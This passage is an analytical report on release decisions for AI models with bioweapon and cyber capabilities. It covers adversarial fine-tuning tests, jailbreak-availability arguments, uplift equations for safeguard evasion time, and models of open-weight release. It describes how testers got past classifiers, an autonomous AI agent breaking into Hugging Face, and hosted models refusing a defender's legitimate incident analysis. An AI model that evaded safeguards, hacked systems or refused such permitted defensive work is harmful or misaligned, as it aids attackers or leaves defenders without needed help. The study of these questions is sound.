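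OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers, using the company's own training methods. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version outperformed human experts. But the retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High, outperformed it on all but one of the main biology tests. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained version and o3 performed about equally.

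The cybersecurity training made little difference. Neither the retrained model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level security puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would risk discovery by making them on a live system.

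OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss adds.

These results were a good basis for the decision, because the test assumed an attacker with far more skill and money than most. They give weaker assurance about the future, because the researchers had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, and they acknowledge that better tools or more extensive training could improve the model further. An open-weight model stays available as such methods improve, so attackers may later gain capabilities that were out of reach in August 2025. The researchers also warn of risk creep across a series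 of open-weight releases.

### ASL-3: acting before the answer is known

Anthropic faced a different problem in May 2025, when it was about to release the hosted model Claude Opus 4. It could not tell in time whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for giving people with a basic scientific education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's rules at the time required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model over that threshold.

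Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the protections before determining whether the model was above the threshold that required them. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them in practice, and it could turn them off if the model proved to be below the threshold. This makes sense in terms of the value of information. If the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm, a developer should use them whether the model is slightly above or below the threshold, so it doesn't need to find out which before deciding.

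Anthropic then had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the main scenario. A person without expertise wants to make a weapon, which takes weeks or months and requires asking the model dozens of questions. To get the answers, this person searches the internet for a universal jailbreak that doesn't make the model's answers much worse. The decisive fact is how often such a jailbreak is publicly available. Anthropic expected one to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

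Part of the evidence came from a public challenge using an earlier version of the company's classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past them on a first question about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight questions, after about 50 hours of work on average. Anthropic had also tested how quickly it could respond to a new jailbreak. It could retrain a classifier in under an hour and test it in another hour or two, though deploying it might take days.

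Anthropic also ran a trial in which 24 people without biology experience wrote plans for obtaining a dangerous virus. Eight used only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model with a working jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both others. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the internet-only group, even though technical problems gave it an extra day. The jailbreak apparently made the model's answers much less useful. But groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model, and Anthropic cautions that the result may not apply to other jailbreaks.

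The estimate of one day in five to ten is useful because Anthropic can check it after release. It depends on how often somebody publishes a new jailbreak and how long each one works. If a repair takes five days, the estimate holds as long as no more than one effective jailbreak appears every 25 to 50 days. Anthropic said it would monitor public forums and black markets, pay for reports of jailbreaks, and watch for other changes that could weaken its argument. After learning of a significant change, the officer in charge of the policy would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. But the company did not name a level of availability at which it would withdraw the model.

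A more serious weakness is that the scenario depends on attackers needing help over many weeks. Having a jailbreak only one day in five would slow such attackers considerably, but someone who can put dozens of questions to the model in a single day, and then work from the answers, may need only that day. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not confident how likely this was, and provisionally left such short interactions out of its main analysis. Whether novices need continuing help may therefore matter more to the release decision. A developer could test this before release by giving one group access for a day and another for several weeks.

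### Mythos Preview: giving defenders time

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was based on a scenario about timing. If everyone got the model at once, attackers could use it to find and exploit software flaws before defenders had fixed them. According to Willison, Anthropic reasoned that the whole software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

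In the model's system card, its published safety assessment, Anthropic treated the large increase in capabilities as decisive, and it could measure that increase before release. It was harder to measure how long defenders would need to repair the flaws, or how soon another developer would offer something similar. Restricted access shows how quickly software companies can repair the flaws, and it reduces the eventual harm because they repair them in the meantime. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing from it.

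Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, according to a passage from the system card quoted in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, a LessWrong discussion. One participant considers whether the policy failed to control a dangerous release or the danger was a specific one that called for a separate response. Either way, a developer that looks only at its existing thresholds can miss a decisive fact. Outsiders also had trouble checking the reasoning. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company failed to publish an analysis of how the new model changed its earlier risk assessment when its policy required one.

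*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release at the time. When Fable 5 followed two months later, the deciding question had shifted from whether the model had dangerous skills to whether ordinary users could reach them. Before the release, testers failed to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, which was evidence on that question. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic still warned that the precautions were imperfect.

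The Amazon researchers' bypass provided more evidence within days of the launch, and Anthropic could still act on it because it controlled the model. Anthropic later said in a system card that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. By then, stronger cyber capabilities alone were no longer enough reason to withhold a model from the public.

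## Calculating whether the cost of evasion deters attackers

In Anthropic's public challenge, the four people who got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons worked for about 50 hours on average. A fraudster who wants one letter would give up long before that, but someone prepared to spend a year making a weapon might regard 50 hours as a minor delay. A developer therefore can't tell whether a measured evasion time will deter attackers without knowing how long they are willing to work.

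Clymer and colleagues calculate this comparison with an uplift model, which provides the risk estimate in their example safety case. In the model, novices try to cause a harm that takes them weeks or months of work.

### The equations

The model needs seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| $D$ | Average damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
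| $f_T(t)$ | Persistence: how attackers are distributed by the time $t$ they will invest before giving up | Expert judgement |
| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | Chance of success after time $t$ without the AI model | Expert judgement |
| $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | The same chance with an unguarded model | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model's abilities |
| $Q$ | Harmful requests per day that an attacker would make to an unguarded model | The same |
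| $E(r)$ | Total time it takes to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests | Paid testers |

The yearly risk without the model is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. To get that average, the analyst takes the chance of success at each length of time, weights it by the share of attackers who persist that long before giving up, and adds up the results (the integral):

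$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The risk with a guarded model has the same form, with a different success curve:

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The uplift is the difference between them:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

The developer can derive the curve for the guarded model from the curve for the unguarded one by adding the time spent on evasion:

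$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Suppose an attacker makes two requests a day to an unguarded model, reaching 100 requests after 50 days. If the model is guarded and evading its safeguards adds 20 days in total, the attacker reaches 100 requests, and the same chance of success, on day 70.

The testers who measure $E(r)$ have several advantages over a real novice. They can take the requests in any order, and they can look for published bypasses or buy them. The developer also hires skilled testers and pays them for succeeding. The measured evasion time should therefore be shorter than a real novice's, which makes the estimated risk too high.

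These tests need to account for daily retraining. A tester who found a universal bypass could get every request on the list answered in an afternoon, but a real attacker would use only a few answers a day, and the developer might block the bypass overnight. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer therefore retrains the safeguards every 24 hours or after every three successful requests, whichever comes first.

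### Evasion time and persistence

Suppose 100 people a year attempt some serious attack. Seventy of them will work on it for up to 10 days, 25 for up to 60 days and five for up to 300 days. Those who finish the work succeed one time in ten. Without AI the work takes 250 days, so only the last five people can finish, and the expected number of successes is 0.5 a year (5 × 0.1). A model without safeguards reduces the work to 50 days. The 25 people with a 60-day limit can now finish too, and expected successes rise to 3 a year (30 × 0.1).

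| | Days needed | Attackers who persist long enough | Expected successes | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 250 | 5 | 0.5 | – |
| Unguarded model | 50 | 30 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Safeguard adds 8 days | 58 | 30 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Safeguard adds 20 days | 70 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safeguard adds 100 days | 150 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The 8-day safeguard does not reduce risk, because the middle group has 60 days and needs only 58. The 20-day safeguard makes the work too long for them, and risk returns to its level without the model. Making the safeguard five times stronger brings no further benefit. The time needed for evasion deters attackers only if it makes the work longer than they are willing to continue, so adding 20 days can stop people who would give up after 60 days but not those who would carry on for 300. Real attackers don't fall into three distinct groups, so each added day would deter a few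 more of them, but most of a safeguard's benefit would still come where many attackers are close to giving up.

Averages can mislead. The average persistence in the example is 37 days (0.7 × 10 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.05 × 300), so an analyst who used only that figure would conclude that nobody finishes a 50-day project and that even the unguarded model is harmless. An average evasion time can cause the same problem. If half the attackers get past the safeguard in 5 days and the other half need 35, the average is still 20 days, but half of the attackers who persist for 60 days now finish in time, and expected successes rise from 0.5 to 1.75. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues treat evasion time as a range of outcomes with different probabilities and keep a separate curve for each tester.

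The least reliable input is how long would-be attackers will persist. A developer can pay testers to measure whether a safeguard adds 8 days or 20, but has to ask experts to estimate persistence because few would-be attackers can be interviewed. If the middle group would persist for 75 days, the 20-day safeguard is as useless as the 8-day one. The break-even value is 70 days, and it would take very good evidence to tell whether the group would persist for 60 days or 75.

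The last equation can also give an absurd answer. If evasion added 300 days, the equation would imply that nobody finishes in time and that releasing the model prevents half an attack a year. In practice, the five most persistent attackers would do the work without the model in 250 days. The analyst should therefore assume that every attacker takes the quicker of the two routes.

The same equations can include measures outside the AI model. Clymer and colleagues leave these measures out of their safety case but explain that they would lower either the damage per success or the chance of success. If suppliers checked their customers more carefully and this halved the chance of success, expected successes with the 8-day safeguard would fall from 3 to 1.5, even though the safeguard would still deter nobody.

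### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but believe developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. However, most of these assumptions can lead the model to either overstate or understate the risk.

| Assumption | Estimated risk is too low if | Estimated risk is too high if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Success takes at least two weeks of work | AI lets somebody succeed in days | – |
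| 2. The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year | The model tempts more people to try | Fear of the police puts people off trying |
| 3. Attempts are independent | Attackers share methods and bypasses | One attack leads to tighter security against the next |
| 4. The model affects risk only through the time needed | It also makes successful attacks more damaging | Defenders benefit from it as well |
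| 5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They get the well-guarded answers elsewhere | They avoid risky questions and make mistakes |
| 6. Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | They ask everything at once when a bypass works | They need more answers, and so more evasion, than the analyst assumed |

The first assumption matters more as AI improves. The two-week minimum excludes the 70 people who stop after 10 days, which makes no difference while the work takes 50 days. If a better model cut the work to eight days, all 100 people could finish and expected successes would be 10, but the calculation would include only 30 attempts and 3 successes.

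The second assumption leaves out the additional people a capable tool can attract. If the model with the 8-day safeguard doubled the number of people who try, with the same distribution of persistence, successes would rise from 3 to 6 and the calculation would miss half of them. Uneven timing doesn't change the yearly total, but the developer can have less time to respond if many attempts begin at once.

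If attacks aren't independent only because they come in clusters, some years will be worse than others, but the expected number of successful attacks stays the same. The estimate is wrong only when one attempt changes another's chance of success, for example when an attacker publishes a bypass.

The equations also use the same distribution of persistence with and without the model. Someone who makes quick progress with AI may stay interested for longer. In the example, the 20-day safeguard would lose all its effect if quick progress kept the middle group going for another two weeks. But attackers may give up sooner if the developer keeps banning their accounts.

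The fifth assumption is that attackers won't get the answers from other sources. This assumption is particularly likely to make a safeguard look better than it is when the safeguard covers only part of a project. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests account for 18 of the 20 days of evasion, and an attacker could find those 20 answers in textbooks in five days. The delay is then seven days (2 + 5) instead of 20, and the safeguard removes none of the uplift, although it seemed to remove all of it.

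For the sixth assumption, Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests per day at an upper bound, as a precaution. This works when testing daily retraining, because it lets the testers get more out of each bypass before the developer closes it. In the equation for the guarded model, it can have the opposite effect. An attacker who needs more answers has to evade the safeguards more often, so if each request takes a fixed time to disguise, doubling the requests per day doubles the estimated delay and lowers the estimated risk. To be cautious in both, a developer would need a high figure for the retraining test and a low one for the equation.

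Being cautious about the baseline also means estimating it low, because uplift is the number of successes with the model minus the number without it. If the work would really take 350 days without AI, nobody would succeed without the model. The five people who get past the 20-day safeguard would then represent an uplift of 0.5 successes, not zero. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative evaluations can raise false alarms and burden AI companies unnecessarily.

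### When the safeguard suddenly fails

The calculation so far assumes that the safeguard's strength stays constant, but someone may publish a universal bypass on any day after release. Clymer and colleagues account for this with a simulation that draws random starting dates for the attempts. Attackers progress at the slower, guarded speed until the bypass appears, then continue from where they are at the unguarded speed. The program counts how many attempts succeed each day, and the researchers average the results over many runs.

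With their example settings, the yearly rate of harm crossed the acceptable threshold three months after the bypass appeared. They assume a developer can correct a dangerous release within one month of recognising the danger, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. That leaves about two months to notice the problem. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three months depend on their settings, so a developer would have to work out both for its own model.

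The delay arises because attackers still have to do the rest of the work. If the evasion time in the 20-day safeguard example is spread evenly over the project, each day of useful work takes an extra 0.4 days (20 ÷ 50), and an attacker saves that time on each day the bypass works. The middle group needs to save 10 days to finish within 60, which takes 25 days of work with the bypass, so a few days' difference in repair time can decide whether the bypass does any harm. If the developer repairs the safeguard within three weeks, the bypass produces no extra successes. If the repair takes 30 days, anyone in the middle group who started between 35 days before the bypass appeared and five days after it will finish in time. That is about 2.7 people (25 × 40 ÷ 365), who add roughly 0.3 successes.

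The simulation assumes that a bypassed model behaves as if it had no safeguards. This probably overstates the danger, because the jailbreak in Anthropic's trial with novices apparently made the model much less useful. The simulation also assumes that a bypass doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, although a widely publicised one could attract new attackers. Finally, it assumes that an attacker's speed depends only on the model and on progress so far. Someone who had saved up a list of refused questions could ask them all on the first day after a bypass and catch up faster than in the simulation.

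None of this helps against attacks that take only a few days, because the harm would come before the repair. Clymer and colleagues leave those attacks to future work. The calculation also depends on the developer's ability to restrict access, so it doesn't apply to open-weight models.

### SaferAI's six steps

The uplift model takes the number of attempts and the damage per success as given, although AI can change both. The nonprofit SaferAI has developed a method that estimates such changes separately. Murray and colleagues describe six steps:

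1. Choose a few representative scenarios from the possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. Their categories for cybersecurity gave 560 combinations.
2. Break each scenario down into attackers, yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step, and damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using historical data and an expert reviewer.
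4. Choose tests of AI models that can indicate how much help a model would give.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times and combine them, which gives a range of possible yearly damage.

Small changes can have a large combined effect in such a calculation because it multiplies the quantities. Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim \$1 million. The expected damage is \$10 million a year. If AI raises all four quantities by half, the damage rises to about \$51 million (1.5 to the power of 4 is about 5.1).

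To test whether their expert reviewers were scrutinising the figures for step 3, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending all 12 to one reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This was a small test, with one reviewer in one field, but it suggests that an expert can at least recognise a badly wrong figure.

### The nine cyber scenarios

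*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the team's first published full application of the method. It models nine kinds of cyberattack and grades attackers on a scale from the research organisation RAND, from 1 (a hobbyist) to 5 (one of the most capable states). The last column shows how the estimated yearly damage changes when attackers have the best AI of late 2025 with no safeguards.

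| Attacker level | Attack | Estimated damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraudulent emails to businesses | Rises most |
| 2 | Stealing data with bought passwords | Rises |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Rises |
| 3 | Flooding a website with traffic until it fails | Rises |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rises |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Falls |
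| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Rises |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Rises |
| 5 | Espionage by a state | Falls |

AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It did not consistently help beginners more than experts, or the reverse. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage.

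The two decreases are partly an artefact. Murray and colleagues report that the estimators expected AI tools to mislead and hinder skilled attackers, which is at least possible. But the estimators also gave much narrower ranges than those in the historical data, and this can lower an average even when the most likely value goes up. Suppose the historical loss per attack is most likely \$1 million, with a range of \$0.5 million to \$19.5 million. The model's formula for the average, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, gives \$4 million. If an estimator raises the most likely loss to \$1.5 million but gives a range of \$0.5 million to \$2.5 million, the average drops to \$1.5 million.

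Most of the estimates came from an AI model. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. Each made some 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then made them again. For the remaining scenarios, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then looked through the results for implausible values.

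In the small-company scenario, where the researchers could compare AI and human estimates, the AI's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70 per cent too low, the total would be 97 per cent too low (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger than the AI's, in places more than ten times as large.

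An estimate can match the human experts' and still be wrong, and the experts made mistakes too. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The AI sometimes predicted that a more capable model would help less. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still rates human specialists as the most valid source, but notes that very few of them know both their own field and AI well. Workshop participants saw simulated experts as a promising supplement if researchers use them in a structured process.

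Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but consider the results useful for comparisons, such as which attacks defenders should prepare for first. Even the comparisons need care, since a narrow range was enough to turn an increase into a decrease. The figures also became outdated quickly. The researchers used a score of 55 per cent on Cybench, one of their two tests, to represent the best AI of the time. By July 2026 the top score was about 93 per cent, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Within a year, AI had therefore largely reached the level on that test that Murray and colleagues had modelled as a future case, with considerably higher damage.

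In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the SaferAI team's summary of its method, one critic questioned whether multiplying all these estimates is worthwhile. The critic argued that it would be more accurate to describe the AI model to experts and ask them directly for the yearly damage. Experts could then allow for attacks becoming more common once they are profitable, and for victims spending more on defence once they lose too much. The SaferAI researchers answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from. But they conceded that their models' biggest drawback is probably a fixed structure that can't respond to such changes, and said they had not yet compared the two approaches. The objection applies equally to the uplift model, which fixes the number of attempts in advance.

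The larger problem with using SaferAI's models to judge a safeguard is that they don't include any safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. This would be simple, but it would lose the connection between access and persistence. In the example with 100 attackers, five of the 30 who could use an unguarded model get past the 20-day safeguard. Multiplying the uplift of 2.5 successes by one-sixth gives about 0.4, but the true uplift is zero because the five who get through are the same people who would have succeeded without AI.

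Anterola and colleagues, who build on SaferAI's method, use a factor of this kind for the conditions of release. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about \$500 billion a year. They calculate that for a model like Claude Mythos Preview to add less than \$1 billion to that, attackers' effective access would have to fall to about 1.5 per cent of what it would be if the model were open to the public. California's law on advanced AI also uses \$1 billion, but for the damage from a single incident rather than a year of attacks. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and they call the result illustrative. They propose it as a target for auditors, who would have to measure how often identity checks fail, how often attackers get past the monitoring, and how easily attackers can take over a legitimate customer's account. A filter that blocks 98.5 per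 cent of harmful requests would not necessarily meet the target, because attackers can keep rewording them.

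## When some attackers can get the same capability elsewhere

The uplift model doesn't cover open-weight releases or attackers who can get the blocked answers elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) covers both. Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get its capability, and those people may include more defenders than serious attackers. A small hospital has fewer options than a state agency, which can steal a model's weights, train its own model on a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign release.

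Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Determined attackers look for a substitute and eventually find one. Defenders also find one, at their own speed. Opportunistic attackers mostly don't look, so their number depends on how easy the developer makes misuse. The developer chooses between four policies:

- Controlled access: the weights stay private, and people use the model through the provider.
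- Defender-first release: selected defenders get the model early, and the public gets the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights: everyone gets the weights at once, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights: everyone gets the weights at once, with few safeguards or none.

### Who waits longer for a substitute

Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate $λ$, so a group that is still looking has the same chance of finding one next month however long it has searched. The probability that a group has found a substitute by time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, and its average wait is $1/\lambda$. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for determined attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

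If the developer withholds the model for a year, determined attackers have a 61 per cent chance of getting a substitute in that time, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. Releasing the model immediately raises both groups' chances of having the capability to 100 per cent, an increase of 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

To compare the groups over the whole future, Commey adds up the time each has the capability, counting later years for less at a discount rate ρ. Someone who finds a substitute at time $T$ keeps it from then on, which is worth $e^{-\rho T}/\rho$. Averaging over all possible values of $T$ gives

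$$A=\frac{1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}$$

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. Discounted access always rises with λ, so withholding the model gives determined attackers an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

Releasing the model isn't justified just because attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. If the model were five times as useful for attack as for defence, releasing it could still add more to attackers' capability than to defenders'. Opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have had almost nothing, would gain nearly the full capability.

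Commey also derives a threshold for a simplified case in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Faster substitution makes controlled access more harmful but leaves the harm from an open release unchanged, so there is at most one speed above which release becomes the better choice. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, no such speed exists, and controlled access is better even when determined attackers find a substitute immediately. "They will get it anyway" is therefore an incomplete argument for release, because it is true only of determined attackers.

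### Giving defenders a head start

Early access protects people only if defenders finish deploying their protection before determined attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate μ. The chance that they finish before the attackers find a substitute is $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$, where λ is now the attackers' rate. The chance that at least one of these events happens within a head start of length τ is $1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}$. Multiplying the two gives the chance of success:

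$$P=\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need an average of two years (μ = 0.5) and attackers find a substitute in an average of three months (λ = 4). A one-year head start succeeds only about 11 per cent of the time. Extending it forever would barely help, because the first factor limits the chance of success to one-ninth. If defenders could also finish in three months on average, the same head start would succeed half the time. With Commey's baseline rates, where defenders need about five months, it succeeds about 70 per cent of the time.

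The Chinese company Z.ai tried a much shorter head start in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. With Commey's baseline rates, a two-week head start succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. This is an overestimate, because a constant rate lets some defenders finish on the first day. Z.ai also used the delay to strengthen its own safeguards.

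Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders more time to patch flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), they had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws of all severities. These shares understate defenders' speed, because some reports were recent and Anthropic may not hear of every patch. Businesses fixing their own code were much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model. Using a single deployment rate for paid staff and volunteers would miss this difference.

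A patch also protects nobody until users install it. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, and each attack cost roughly \$1,000 to produce. Commey's equations leave out this kind of help to attackers. An analyst who uses them should count deployment as finished when users have the update, which can be well after the maintainers write it.

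### When removable safeguards are worth having

Commey assumes that determined attackers strip the default safeguards from an open-weight model at no cost. The safeguards can still be worthwhile if they deter enough opportunistic misuse to outweigh the friction they cause for defenders. In the simplified case, the advantage of a safeguarded release over a minimally restricted one is

$$\frac{\delta m-\beta f d+b_G-b_O}{\rho}+I_O-I_G$$

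| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | Share of opportunistic misuse that the safeguards deter | 0.62 |
| $m$ | Yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards | 0.62 |
| $f$ | Share of the defensive capability lost to friction | 0.13 |
| $d$ | Defensive capability the model provides | 1.50 |
| $\beta$ | Harm prevented by each unit of defensive capability | 1 (assumed) |
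| $b_G$, $b_O$ | Other yearly benefits, with and without safeguards | 0.34, 0.40 |
| $I_G$, $I_O$ | One-time loss because nobody can recall the weights, with and without safeguards | 0.38, 0.52 |
| $\rho$ | Discount rate | 0.35 |

Commey gives no baseline for β, the weight on defence. Setting it to 1 is an assumption that losing one unit of defensive capability is as bad as one unit of harm.

Friction then causes a loss of 0.195 a year (1 × 0.13 × 1.50), and the loss of other benefits adds 0.06. The safeguards also reduce the one-time loss by 0.14, which is equivalent to 0.049 a year (0.14 × 0.35). This leaves a net loss of 0.206 a year before counting the opportunistic misuse they deter, so they break even when $0.62\delta=0.206$, or when δ is about 0.33. Safeguards that deter more than a third of opportunistic misuse are worth having, even if they stop no determined attackers.

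Changing either of two inputs could easily reverse this result. If β is 2, the break-even deterrence rises to about 65 per cent, slightly more than the 62 per cent Commey assumes, and the safeguards do more harm than good. If opportunistic misuse would cause less than 0.206 of harm a year, even safeguards that deterred all of it would do more harm than good.

The evidence on deterrence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. But they may not need to remove them themselves, because others publish modified copies, as happened with Stable Diffusion. Deterrence therefore probably declines after a release, while Commey holds it constant. Some current safeguards are also weak from the start. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally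 refused a task but complied after testers asked again a few times. Unlike the testers, though, some opportunistic attackers would stop at the first refusal.

Friction from safeguards can slow defenders, as an incident in July 2026 shows. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. As Commey recounts, commercial hosted models refused requests that contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face had the skill and equipment to switch. A skilled defender can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, just as an attacker can. This friction therefore mostly affects defenders with few specialists, who are likely to be the slowest to find a substitute.

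### How the ranking depends on the chosen ranges

For the full comparison, Commey assumes that harm rises more steeply as attackers get further ahead of defenders. The second column of the table gives each policy's net benefit at the baseline values, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. Commey also tests 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, spread evenly over a plausible range for each, and repeats this with wider ranges. The last two columns show how often each policy was best.

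| Policy | Net benefit at baseline | Best in original ranges (per cent) | Best in wider ranges (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6 | 33.4 |
| Defender-first release | −1.067 | 31.3 | 23.7 |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3 | 32.3 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

Defender-first release is narrowly the best option at the baseline, with a head start of 1.72 years. Commey capped the head start at two years and warns against treating its length as a recommendation.

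Commey counted every combination equally, but nobody knows how likely each one is, so the 43.6 per cent share is not the probability that safeguarded open weights are the best policy. In a third set of runs, which used the narrowest ranges, controlled access won only 7.7 per cent of the time, compared with 32.3 per cent under the widest ranges, although the equations and the baseline were the same.

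For example, suppose controlled access is best whenever yearly harm from opportunistic misuse exceeds 1.1, and nothing else matters. Commey's narrow range for this harm is 0.25 to 1.10, so controlled access is never best there. It is best 23 per cent of the time in the original range of 0.10 to 1.40, and 39 per cent in the wide range of 0 to 1.80. An analyst could therefore make a preferred option come out best more often by choosing the ranges.

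Some of Commey's choices also count against controlled access. Commey always sets the other benefits of open release at least as high as those of controlled access. Commey also sets the risk of a catastrophic failure at the provider, such as a break-in, to zero in the baseline, so varying it can only make controlled access look worse. Such failures are possible, but an analyst who doubted that open release brings larger benefits would get a different ranking.

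The study is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access won 25.3 per cent of the time when determined attackers found substitutes slowly (the lowest quarter of the range) and 12.9 per cent when they found them quickly. Opportunistic misuse made a much larger difference. Controlled access won 2.5 per cent of the time when such misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest. A developer deciding whether to publish weights may therefore learn more by studying opportunistic attackers than by estimating how soon a foreign intelligence service will find a substitute.

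### Where the assumptions fail

Substitutes arrive at irregular intervals, when somebody publishes a model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured, for each major open-weight release, how much earlier a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. At the baseline rates, this gives a 30 per cent chance (0.61 × 0.50) that after one year determined attackers have a substitute and defenders don't. But a published model becomes available to both groups on the same day. If both were waiting for the same release, attackers would gain this advantage only if they could put the model to use sooner.

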